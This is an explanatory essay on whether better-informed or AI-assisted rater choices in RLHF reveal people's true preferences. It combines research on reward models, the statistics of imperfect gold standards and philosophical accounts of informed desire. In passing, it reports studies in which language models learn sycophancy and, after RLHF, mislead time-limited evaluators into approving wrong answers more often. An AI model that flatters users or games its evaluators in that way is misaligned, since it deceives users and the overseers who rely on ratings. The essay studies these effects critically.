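# Can informed or assisted rater verdicts serve as the gold standard for true preferences?

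## What does it mean to treat an informed verdict as the true preference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. Developers show a person, called a rater, two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the system to produce more answers of the kind raters pick. Raters often work quickly and on subjects they know little about.

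A common remedy is to give some raters reference material, more time, specialist training, or help from a second AI system. Researchers then treat these raters' choices as what people really want, and count an ordinary rater's different choice as a mistake. Often that is fair. A rater who approves a dangerous drug combination because nobody mentioned the danger has clearly made a mistake. But the remedy assumes that the better-equipped rater's choice shows a true preference, meaning what the rater wanted all along. That assumption can be false even when the extra information is accurate.

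### How choices between two answers train a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method for training a language model on human preferences. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often didn't do what a user asked. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

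The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a single number, $r(x,y)$. In the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' numbers fixes the chance that a rater picks one over the other:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

If three raters in four pick A, a reward model that fits them exactly scores A about 1.1 higher than B (the natural logarithm of 3), whatever the raters' reasons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes raters marking how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of five or eight steps, and developers then reducing the mark to a binary signal. The winning answer is also better only in comparison with the other one, and both may be wrong.

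Companies still collect such choices. In the system card (safety document) it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to crowd workers.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states the assumption behind the formula, which is that raters who disagree are giving noisy readings of one fixed preference, so the noise averages out with enough ratings. Averaging removes scattered errors, but not an error that most raters make in the same direction. If 70 raters in 100 fall for a confident falsehood, 10,000 raters will supply about 7,000 votes for it, and the reward model will learn the falsehood more firmly than before. This is the main reason to want better-informed raters and not simply more of them.

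### The inference from reversal to mistake

Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, shows why researchers compare the two kinds of rater. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the habit in five commercial assistants and asked whether the assistants had learned it from human raters. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an RLHF dataset on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

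That finding leaves two possible explanations. Raters may like agreement for its own sake, or they may fail to notice when the agreeable answer is false. The right fix depends on which is true. If raters can spot the falsehood and prefer the truth, a developer can just collect more ratings. So Sharma and colleagues built 266 popular misconceptions into prompts and had crowd workers choose between a reply that corrected the misconception and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. The workers had no internet access, and they were not the users who held the false belief, so the persuasive reply was not flattering them. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues read this as a limit on what raters can detect, and called for methods that go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings".

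Suppose a trained model does something bad, and ordinary raters choose an answer with the bad feature over one without it. Their choice is the naive verdict. Researchers then show the same pair to raters who have more knowledge, evidence or time, whose choice is an informed verdict, or to raters who have an AI system's help, whose choice is an assisted verdict. If these raters still choose the bad answer, researchers call the behaviour a preference, meaning that people want it and the model learned it from them. If they switch, which is called a reversal, researchers call the naive verdict a mistake.

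Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, draw the inference more openly than most. They distinguish ordinary ratings, which individuals give under time limits, from an "oracle" reward, which represents what developers truly want and is usually established by untimed experts. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often and its answers 6.0 or 9.4 points more often, depending on the reward model, but the share that was correct barely changed. When the model was wrong about a passage, evaluators judged its answer correct 65.1% of the time under one reward model, up from 41.0% before training.

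In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded people reversing their own ratings. Participants used a chatbot to shop for a product that had to meet an assigned requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. A chatbot trained on simulated ratings from before the outcome was known saw its average rating fall from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5, and the regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to keep or return the item, was 64%. For a chatbot trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account, the average barely changed (3.69, then 3.71) and the regret rate was 23%.

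*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives evidence for the other case, where people keep choosing the suspect answer. In one of its studies, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, where chance would give a third. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. By the usual reasoning their choice is a preference, since they had tried the alternatives. They knew how each assistant felt to use, but a few short conversations could hardly have shown them the slow effect on their human relationships that the paper's title describes. Whether their choice was informed depends on which information is relevant,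 and in practice the researcher decides that.

The inference has nonetheless become ordinary practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "fluent wrong answer is preferred" among the common errors in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels to counter it, though it notes that some tasks have no single correct preference. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives a more general version, taking human values to be roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection".

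### What a gold standard has to be

Calling the naive verdict a mistake because the informed verdict differs uses the informed verdict as a gold standard, a reference measurement that people treat as correct and score other measurements against. Medical researchers have thought hardest about gold standards, because doctors judge a new test by comparing it with the best existing one. Researchers often assume that the existing test is "error free", as *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* observes, although no test is perfect. A usable gold standard therefore has to measure the same quantity as the measurement it scores, err less often, and make errors that are independent of the errors it is supposed to expose.

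The informed and uninformed verdicts must measure the same thing, a requirement that is easy to overlook because both come as a choice between A and B. The experiment by Wen and colleagues meets it, because the researchers asked evaluators which answer was correct and paid them more for getting it right, so the timed evaluators and the untimed experts had the same goal. In open-ended rating the target is much vaguer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three large sets of human choices and measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the last, and much of it came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading model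 labelled invalid, the margin was +23.4 points among visitors to a public model-comparison site and −2.3 among annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values. The researchers conclude that the measured preference depends partly on who is asked and on what judgment the procedure calls for. An informed rater who has new instructions and understands the job differently may therefore be answering a different question. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) raises the related problem that people asked what they want from AI often name truthfulness but may prefer something else in use, and it isn't obvious which of the two an informed verdict should match.

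Raters may also have no existing preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that RLHF assumes each rater already has a preference about the answers, whereas people often construct one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Informed raters have to err less often on the items in question, and expertise does not guarantee that they will. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI tools that look for inflammation at the roots of teeth, examines what happens when the reference is weak. One study that checked dentists' X-ray readings against tissue samples found that the dentists caught 27% of the disease. Suppose an AI tool catches 90% of what the dentists catch and otherwise behaves as they do. Its makers can report a sensitivity of 90%, but the tool will find only about 26% of actual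 disease.

The same review shows why independence matters. One commercial tool had a sensitivity of 92.3% when scored against two people who had read the same X-rays. In another evaluation, the same family of tools had a sensitivity of 47.9% when scored against three-dimensional scans, which specialists had read without seeing the X-rays. The two evaluations also differed in size and patients, so the reference may not explain the whole gap. But a tool and a human reading the same X-ray will both miss a lesion that doesn't show on it, and the shared miss counts as agreement.

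Suppose raters judge 100 questions, each with one right answer and one wrong one. If naive raters choose wrongly on 30 of them and informed raters on 10, the number of reversals depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap.

| Overlap of the errors | Reversals | Old errors corrected | New errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed raters err only where naive raters also err | 20 | 20 | 0 |
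| The errors are unrelated | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| The errors never coincide | 40 | 30 | 10 |

A researcher who scored the naive raters against the informed ones would report an error rate of 20%, 34% or 40%, when the true rate is 30% in every case. Medical statisticians describe the same pattern when a test is scored against an imperfect reference. According to *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic scales for a syndrome*, reference errors that are unrelated to the test's errors make the test look worse than it is, and related errors can bias the result either way. Strongly related errors make the test look better. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns that independence often can't be assumed when the test and the reference rest on the same process. Informed raters usually read the same polished answers as naive raters, so they probably share some errors.

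Shared errors also damage the other half of the inference. In the first row of the table both groups choose the wrong answer on 10 questions. The informed raters "still choose the bad answer" there, and a researcher following the rule would record 10 preferences for falsehood that nobody holds. (It is sometimes possible to estimate a rater's error rate with no gold standard at all, but only by assuming something about how errors overlap.)

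### Two invented examples

In the factual example, a user takes a prescribed drug and asks whether it is safe to add a certain supplement. Answer A is fluent but wrong. It says that the two go well together, that plenty of people take both, and that there is no need to worry. Answer B correctly and bluntly tells the user not to combine them, because the supplement interferes with the drug, and to speak to a pharmacist. Suppose 70 of 100 naive raters choose A. A reward model fitted to their choices will score the dangerous answer about 0.85 higher than the safe one. The researchers then show the raters the entry on this combination in a drug-interaction reference, and most of those who chose A switch to B.

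The claim about naive verdicts has some experimental support. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted language models to answer either assertively or cautiously and had crowd workers mark the factual errors. The workers found too few errors, and they missed more in the assertive answers. Their marks were compared with the three researchers' own marking of 300 examples for each type of error. The researchers concede that their marking is not strictly unbiased, so the direction of the shortfall is more trustworthy than its exact size.

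In the tone example, a user asks how to register with a doctor in a new city. Both answers give the same correct steps, but one is warm, sympathising about the move and offering to help with anything else, while the other is curt. A naive rater chooses the warm answer. An AI assistant then tells the rater that warm answers encourage people to depend on chatbots, and the rater switches to the curt one.

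The assistant's remark might be right, but it stretches a finding about flattery to cover a kind sentence about moving house. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) ties dependence to AI that unconditionally validates the user, and people in its experiments liked such AI. Varying friendly phrasing alone did not change users' social judgments, though it did affect how they saw the model.

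### Three readings of one reversal

In both examples the rater switched answers, which can happen in three ways. The new information may have corrected an old error. It may have introduced a new error, because it was false, misleading or irrelevant, or because the rater deferred to it. Or it may have changed what the rater prefers, in which case each verdict was accurate when the rater gave it.

A simple model of choice shows why the switch cannot tell these apart. Suppose a rater weighs several qualities of an answer, such as truth, warmth or brevity. Let $w_i$ be how much the rater cares about quality $i$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be how much of it the rater believes answers A and B to have. The rater chooses A when

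$$D = \sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

is above zero, and B when it is below. A reversal means that $D$ has changed sign. Either the beliefs moved, towards the truth or away from it, or the weights did.

In the tone example, let A be the warm answer, with one unit more warmth than the curt answer, and let the rater give warmth a weight of 2. Suppose first that the rater gives a weight of 3 to avoiding dependence but has never connected it with warmth. Then $D = 2$ and the warm answer wins. If the assistant persuades the rater that the warm answer is one unit worse for dependence, $D = 2 - 3 = -1$ and the curt answer wins. This is a correction if the claim about dependence is true of the answer and a new error if it is not. Now suppose the rater believed all along that the warm answer was one unit worse for dependence, but gave avoiding dependence a weight of only 1. Then $D = 2 - 1 = 1$ at the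 start. If the assistant dwells on the danger until the rater raises that weight to 3, $D$ again falls to $-1$, but this time the rater's preference has changed and their beliefs have not. The verdicts alone cannot distinguish these cases, because in each one the rater switches from the warm answer to the curt one.

Ordinary rating data do little to separate them. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, researchers typically see the prompt, the answers and a label for the preferred answer. They cannot always tell which rater gave which label, and they usually have no measure of the rater's state or of what the rater had seen before. Sharma and colleagues' regression has the same problem for a different reason. Its features are GPT-4's descriptions of the answers, not the raters' beliefs about them, so a low weight on truthfulness could mean that raters care little about truth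 or that they can't tell which answers are true.

A high rate of reversal doesn't show that the informed verdict is the true preference, since a persuasive false note can change as many raters' verdicts as a true one. Raters may also switch for different reasons. If 40 move from a warm answer to a curt one, some may have remembered a concern they already had, some may have gone along with the assistant, and others may have come to care about something new.

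Most people would still call the factual example a correction, and with good reason, because the drug and the supplement do interact and we can safely assume that a person asking about safety wants to avoid harm. The two verdicts alone don't establish this. If raters instead saw an outdated reference entry that wrongly declared the combination safe, those who began with B might switch to A. The data would then show the same kind of reversal, but it would be a new error. No such fact can settle the tone example. Even if research established whether warmth breeds dependence, someone would still have to decide how much dependence matters compared with a kinder answer.

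Which verdict a developer should train on depends on why the rater's verdict changed. The later verdict belongs in the training data if the rater corrected a mistake, and the earlier one does if the rater made a new mistake. If the rater's preference changed, neither verdict is wrong, and the developer has to decide which preference the model should serve, knowing that the developer's own assistant caused the change.

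## Why would a better-informed judgment count as what someone really wants?

The idea that people really want what they would choose with better information is much older than AI. Philosophers and economists developed it to explain well-being, meaning what is good for a person. Many of them wanted to base well-being on the person's own wants, so that no outsider could impose a list of good things. But wants often rest on errors. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also lack a desire for something they would love, such as pineapple, because they have never tasted it. So defenders of the idea base well-being on what a person would want if informed, rather than on what the person wants now.

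An AI developer is in a similar position. The developer wants to give people what they want without deciding for them, but sees some raters choose dangerous drug advice. If the informed verdict is the rater's own deeper preference, the developer can overrule the naive verdict and still claim to follow the rater. Whether that claim is justified depends on what "informed" means, and the main accounts define it quite differently.

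### Five definitions

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed to settle which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is the more desirable. On this test, being informed means having had both experiences. Reading both answers about the supplement doesn't give a rater experience of what happens to someone who follows them. Mill's test also relies on other people's experience, so it works only if the judges are enough like the person whose good is at stake.

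Roderick Firth described a far more extreme judge in 1952. He defined a right act as one that any "ideal observer" would approve of. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every situation, has no personal stake or emotional involvement, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right. The same restriction is useful in rating. Raters can learn how often people come to rely on warm chatbots, but telling them that warm answers are bad would supply the judgment they are being asked to make. Firth's observer can't show what an individual prefers, though. Two raters who disagree about warmth would consult the same observer, who might settle whether a chatbot ought to be warm but not whether either rater wants it to be.

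The economist John Harsanyi came closest to the reasoning that AI researchers now use. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. His later *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* uses the terms "actual" and "informed" preferences, and calls an actual preference "mistaken" if it disagrees with the informed one. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he believes it works best, but medicine A is the one that would help, so his informed preference is for A.

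Harsanyi's definitions make any verdict that differs from the informed one a mistake. But he held that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. We can observe what a rater chooses after reading a reference note, but this is only evidence of what the rater would choose with all the relevant information, and it is only as good as the note. Harsanyi also refused to count preferences that rest on self-deception, such as tastes that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. This would exclude the preference of an expert who marks the austere answer higher because experts are supposed to like austerity, even though the expert knows more than the naive rater. Harsanyi didn't expect informed people to agree with each other either. He thought most dying patients would choose to continue with strong painkillers, but noted that Freud refused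 them so that he could think clearly, and Harsanyi's theory accepts both choices.

In 1979, Richard Brandt turned the hypothetical into something like a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with logic and the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at moments when they can have an effect. Brandt counted the desire as rational if it would survive this process. His test was whether the facts would cause the person to lose the desire, not whether losing it would be a sensible response to them.

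Peter Railton saw that an informed person's own wants can be a poor guide for someone who lacks the information. A person who knows a city perfectly doesn't want a map, but would want their lost self to want one. So in 1986 Railton defined the good of a person, A, in terms of A+, a version of A with full factual knowledge and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A's good is whatever A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want", as quoted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of Railton's collected essays. Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton took a person's good to be a natural fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so A can be wrong about it.

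Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a series of definitions of what is good for a person, each of which corrects the one before. Under the simplest, something is good for me if and only if I desire it. Under the full-information version, it is good for me if and only if I would desire it after learning all about it and its consequences. Under Railton's version, it is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, acting as my adviser and considering my situation, would want me to want it.

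### Why information should give a want authority

David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" raised a basic difficulty for all these theories. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to fix a slow watch, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a slow watch would also be right, and nobody would have a reason to fix it. Enoch argued that anyone who bases well-being on wants faces the same problem. If wanting a thing makes it good, an improved want can't be more accurate, because there is no separate fact for it to match.

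The difficulty doesn't arise in the drug example, because the drug and the supplement interact whatever any rater thinks. Giving raters a reference entry makes their verdicts more accurate, like charging the watch. But those verdicts then measure safety rather than preference, so a developer can trust them without a theory of true preferences. In the tone example, there may be no fact about which answer is better apart from what people want, so Enoch's question still needs an answer.

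Sobel argues that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they want. For example, a woman who longs for her sweetheart may want a marriage she has imagined, when the real one would be different. Only a desire formed with an accurate idea of the option, including what it would feel like, is a desire for that option as it is. Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they say they didn't "really want" something. He compares this to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the organisers cleanse the tasters' palates between flavours, vary the order and make sure everyone is equally hungry. They can do this without any view about which flavour should win, because they only want tasters to react to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used that morning.

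This is probably the best reason to trust an informed verdict. It works for the drug example, where the rater wanted a safe answer and wrongly thought that A was one. It works less well for the tone example, where the rater who chose the warm answer had read all of it and knew what it was like to read. The rater may have been wrong about its effects, and Sobel's argument would apply to that mistake. But the argument doesn't support using information that changes the rater in some other way without changing what they believe about the answers.

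In *On Preferences and Promises*, a reply to Harsanyi, Regan (1985) distinguishes desires that still depend on a false belief from desires that only began with one. Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, but Brown has moved to Los Angeles, so anyone can see why Jones should drop the wish. Now suppose an adult wants to achieve something in art. The desire began in childhood with a false belief about how to please a parent, but the artist now wants it for its own sake. Brandt's treatment might remove the desire. Regan asks why anyone should then satisfy the hypothetical preference instead of the one the artist actually has.

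Regan raises two objections to the natural answer, that people will be happier without desires that grew out of errors. First, reflection may replace wants that a person could have satisfied with wants that nobody can satisfy, leaving the person frustrated. Second, the answer depends on enjoyment being the real good, but preference theorists turned to preferences because they had given up on enjoyment as an account of the good. Regan still thinks reflection is desirable, even morally required, but he denies that someone who takes preference satisfaction as the basic good can explain why.

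Sobel's reply to Enoch partly answers Regan's challenge, since it explains what is wrong with a want based on a mistaken view of its object. It doesn't help with the artist, who has an accurate view of art but came to love it for a bad reason. So the case for treating information as authoritative is clear when it shows that a means won't serve an end, or that an option isn't what the person took it to be. The case is much weaker when information changes what a person wants for its own sake.

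### Can one person know enough, and still be the same person?

Some of the best-known objections concern whether a fully informed self could exist. To compare all the lives open to someone, the informed self has to know what each would be like from the inside. Sobel, who defends informed desires against Enoch, had argued in 1994 that this is impossible. In one of his examples, someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody would.

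In *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger Gwern sets out the rest of Sobel's 1994 argument. The informed self might live the possible lives one after another. But if it remembers the earlier lives, it will not live the later ones as an ordinary person would. It might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Then its verdicts from inside the different lives may conflict, and it has no obvious way to choose among them.

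Connie Rosati made a similar argument about character in 1995. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) describes her example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that no settled personality would be left to prefer either life. Norlin doubts that Rosati proves such an adviser impossible, and thinks she shows only that trying to imagine one runs into trouble.

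Several defenders answer that the objection demands too much precision. Gwern points out that it assumes an informed judge who never errs, a standard that hardly any moral theory could meet. Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis Gwern discusses, proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, much as people accept rough comparisons of ice cream flavours. Others limit the information. Norlin suggests that "full" information could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept that account. Fumagalli (2025) goes further in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He defends "informed" preferences, which a person can form from accurate information and considered judgment. He concedes that "ideal" preferences, which the person would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers, don't work.

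Even if a fully informed self is possible, Don Loeb doubted in 1995 that it would have any authority. He thought it would be so different from the original person that it is hard to see why its motives, even those on the person's behalf, should bear on that person's good. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, expresses the intuition behind such worries, which is that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own.

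Rosati's version of the worry involves a person who freely points out friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts, the informed adviser has to feel for the friends. The actual person may lack that capacity and be unmoved by what the adviser wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related charge of Rosati's, that the theory identifies people with whatever motivates them now and so can't address what kind of person to become. He counts a person's ideals among their motives, so an informed self who comes closer to those ideals is less of a stranger to that person.

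Railton's adviser was meant to deal with the gap between a person's informed and actual selves, and it partly succeeds. In Shemmer's example, a fully informed self who has tasted many good wines wants an expensive bottle for himself, but wouldn't want his untrained self to buy it, because the untrained self would get too little from it to justify the price. But Shemmer points out that the adviser needs a standard for making such adjustments, and Railton doesn't supply one. An adviser could want things for me that serve its own goals, as a man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is the very thing to be defined.

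Shemmer's substitute is that the adviser must be able in principle to justify the advice to the actual person, or at least to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. He illustrates the need for it with a religious conversion. Suppose that my informed self converts, and that the facts permit this without requiring it. My informed self now wants me to convert too, but nothing in the facts makes it reasonable for me to do so. (Shemmer argues that even with this repair, the theory doesn't match ordinary ideas of well-being.)

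Allan Gibbard, another critic, observed that vivid knowledge can kill a harmless appetite. A diner who pictured in detail what was happening in everyone's stomach might lose all wish to eat with friends. The wish would then fail Brandt's test, though there was nothing wrong with it. Vividness does sometimes seem to help. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who is about to buy a $10,000 grand piano and knows that the same money would save several lives. If he imagined those lives vividly enough, he would give the money away. Many people would say that Denny would then see his choice more clearly, while the diner would only have lost the pleasure of the meal. Both would change their minds by attending closely to true facts, so the process alone cannot explain the difference.

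Railton's account, in which a better-informed self advises the actual one, can deal with the diner example. An adviser who knows all about digestion, and has lost the wish to eat in company, could still want the ignorant self to enjoy the meal. Another solution is to exclude facts about digestion as irrelevant to whether to dine with friends. That is plausible, but someone then has to decide which facts are relevant.

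### What carries over to two short answers

The problem of holding every experience in one mind mostly disappears when a rater compares two answers of a few hundred words rather than two lives. Norlin contrasts choosing between lives with choosing ice cream, where trying licorice doesn't leave a person with different tastes than trying peach would have. Reading a warm answer and then a curt one is like tasting two flavors, and the rater can keep both in view along with a page from a drug reference. Slow effects are an exception. Warm answers might make people depend on chatbots over months of use, and a rater can't learn what that is like by rereading the answers.

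The worry about a changed self is also weaker when the same rater gives both verdicts, because someone who has read one entry on drug interactions is still recognisably the same person. But developers often get informed verdicts from specialists instead. Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton all define a person's real wants by what *that* person would want, so a pharmacist's verdict is not a naive rater's true preference on any of their definitions. It can substitute for one only if the two people share the goal that the information serves, as they surely do for drug safety. They may not share preferences about how long, technical or friendly an explanation should be, where the pharmacist may be like the man with the trained palate. Railton's approach suggests that it would be better to ask specialists to choose the answer they would want someone without their training to receive. Shemmer's complaint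 applies to this too, because specialists would still need to know what to adjust for.

Limiting the information removes most of the problems about whole lives, but it also loses an advantage of full information. No further fact can overturn a fully informed verdict. A verdict based on limited information could still be overturned, and a rater who knows more may be further from the fully informed verdict than one who knows less.

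The tone example shows how. In the version where the rater already cared about dependence, the assistant's remark took $D$ from $2$ to $2 - 3 = -1$, and the curt answer won. Now suppose that the remark was true, and that there is a second true fact, which the assistant left out. People who have just moved are more likely to finish registering with a doctor after a friendly reply. If the rater gives that a weight of 2 and the warm answer is one unit better for it, then

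$$D = 2 - 3 + 2 = 1$$

and the warm answer wins again. The numbers are invented, but the pattern needs nothing unusual. The naive verdict agrees with the verdict on both facts, and the verdict on one fact disagrees with them. A developer who stopped after the assistant's remark would record a mistake that the rater had not made.

Fumagalli accepts that information comes in degrees and argues that how much a person needs can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. That seems right, but someone has to set the amount. Behavioural welfare economists, who try to work out what people really want from their flawed choices, disagree about whether this can be done without value judgments. Fumagalli cites two critics, McQuillin and Sugden, who call even the notion of complete information "inescapably normative".

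One way to set the amount is to treat any true information that would change the verdict as relevant. This would include the diner's thoughts about digestion, and also a harrowing but accurate account of a lonely man who talked only to a chatbot, which might temporarily turn a rater against kind sentences. A narrower rule would count only information that bears on something the rater already wants. That fits Regan's distinction because it treats information as a guide to means, and it keeps the developer from choosing the rater's ends. But to apply this rule, the developer has to know what the rater wanted before receiving the information, and a choice between two answers doesn't show that.

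If the rater in the tone example wanted all along to keep people from depending on chatbots, the assistant's remark is relevant, and the switch to the curt answer deserves the same respect as Jones's decision not to go to Chicago. This assumes that the remark is true of one friendly sentence and that the assistant left out nothing equally important. If the rater came to care about dependence only through the conversation, the case is closer to Shemmer's convert. Someone who knows the facts about dependence could reasonably care more about preventing it than about kindness, or the reverse. The assistant could explain the new preference to the rater, but could not show that the old one was unreasonable.

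Treating the informed rater as an adviser doesn't produce a single verdict here either. An adviser who fully understood dependence might want the curt answer for a user who spends every evening with a chatbot, and the warm one for a user who has just arrived in a city where they know nobody. The rater sees only a question about registering with a doctor and can't tell which user asked it.

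## When does extra information plainly correct a mistake?

The supplement example avoids most of these problems, because the reference entry changes only what the rater believes. In cases like this, a theorem published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967 supports the informed verdict. Good proved that someone who can look at relevant evidence for free before choosing should expect to do at least as well by looking. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that L. J. Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954 and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

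### The proof

Suppose a person has to pick one of several options and could first learn which of several findings is true. Let $P(k)$ be the probability of finding $k$, and let $V(j,k)$ be how good the person expects option $j$ to be if $k$ is the finding. Someone who chooses at once picks a single option and keeps it whatever the finding would have been, so the best they can expect is

$$\max_j \sum_k P(k)\,V(j,k)$$

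Someone who looks first can pick the best option for each finding, and can expect

$$\sum_k P(k)\,\max_j V(j,k)$$

The second quantity, the average of the maxima, is never smaller than the first, the maximum of the averages. After any finding, a person who looks can still choose the option that would have won without looking, and will switch only if another option is better. The two quantities are equal when the same option is best under every finding.

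Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that picks the best tax regime for each American state will get a total net income at least as high as one that applies a single regime everywhere, because it could always choose the same regime for every state.

### A hundred supplement questions

Imagine 100 questions like the supplement one. Each has a fluent answer A and a blunt answer B, exactly one of them is right, and A is right in 60 of the 100. A rater who knows only this should pick A every time and will be right 60 times.

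Now suppose the rater has a reference work that supports the right answer 80% of the time, whether that answer is A or B. Of the 60 questions where A is right, it supports A on 48 and B on 12. Of the 40 where B is right, it supports B on 32 and A on 8. A is therefore right on 48 of the 56 questions where the work supports A (86%), and B is right on 32 of the 44 where it supports B (73%). The rater should follow the work in both cases, and will then be right on 80 of the 100 questions.

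Even this ideal rater makes new mistakes. The rater switches from A to B on 44 questions, but the naive verdict was correct on 12 of them. On another 8 questions, the reference supports A when B is right, so the rater keeps a wrong verdict. A researcher who used the informed verdicts as the gold standard would report 44 naive errors, but only 32 of those are real, and the true total is 40.

The picture changes with the quality of the reference. These are the results for a rater who always follows it:

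| How often the reference is right | Reversals | Rightly | Wrongly | Rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 44 | 32 | 12 | 80% |
| 55% | 49 | 22 | 27 | 55% |

In the last row, the rater should ignore the reference. When it supports B, B is right only 22 times in 49, so an ideal rater would stay with A and keep an accuracy of 60%. A credulous rater is less accurate than one who never consulted the reference, and also reverses more verdicts than any other rater in the table. A developer who took reversals as a sign of useful information would therefore rate the worst reference highest.

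*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a 2022 textbook, gives the same kind of result for someone who starts with no idea which of two answers is right. Evidence that is right with probability $q$ is worth $q - 1/2$. It also points out that evidence can shift a person's beliefs and still be worth nothing for their decision. Suppose a rater thinks calling a dangerous combination safe is ten times as bad as warning someone off a harmless one. Even when the 80% reference backs A, there is a 14% chance that A is wrong, and ten times 14% is more than 86%. This rater should pick B on all 100 questions, with or without the reference. Scored for accuracy, the rater makes 60 mistakes, but each choice is sensible given what they care about and could know.

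### Where the guarantee fails

Good's theorem concerns expectations. Ahmed and Salow stress that a tip may mislead, and that listening to it is better only by the person's own judgment before hearing it. The evidence also has to be free in every sense, including time. It isn't free for a rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison and has to read ten pages of pharmacology for each one.

Getting the information must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when asked whether he is sure it is dry, says yes, because he lit it a little while ago. Schwarz gives an example closer to rating in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography for its suspense, and could find out who the villain is before choosing. After finding out, the reader would sensibly take the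 biography, but would have had a better evening by choosing without knowing. A rater who reads a plot summary before comparing two short mysteries written by an AI system is in the same position, so the rater's informed verdict is a poor guide to what readers will enjoy.

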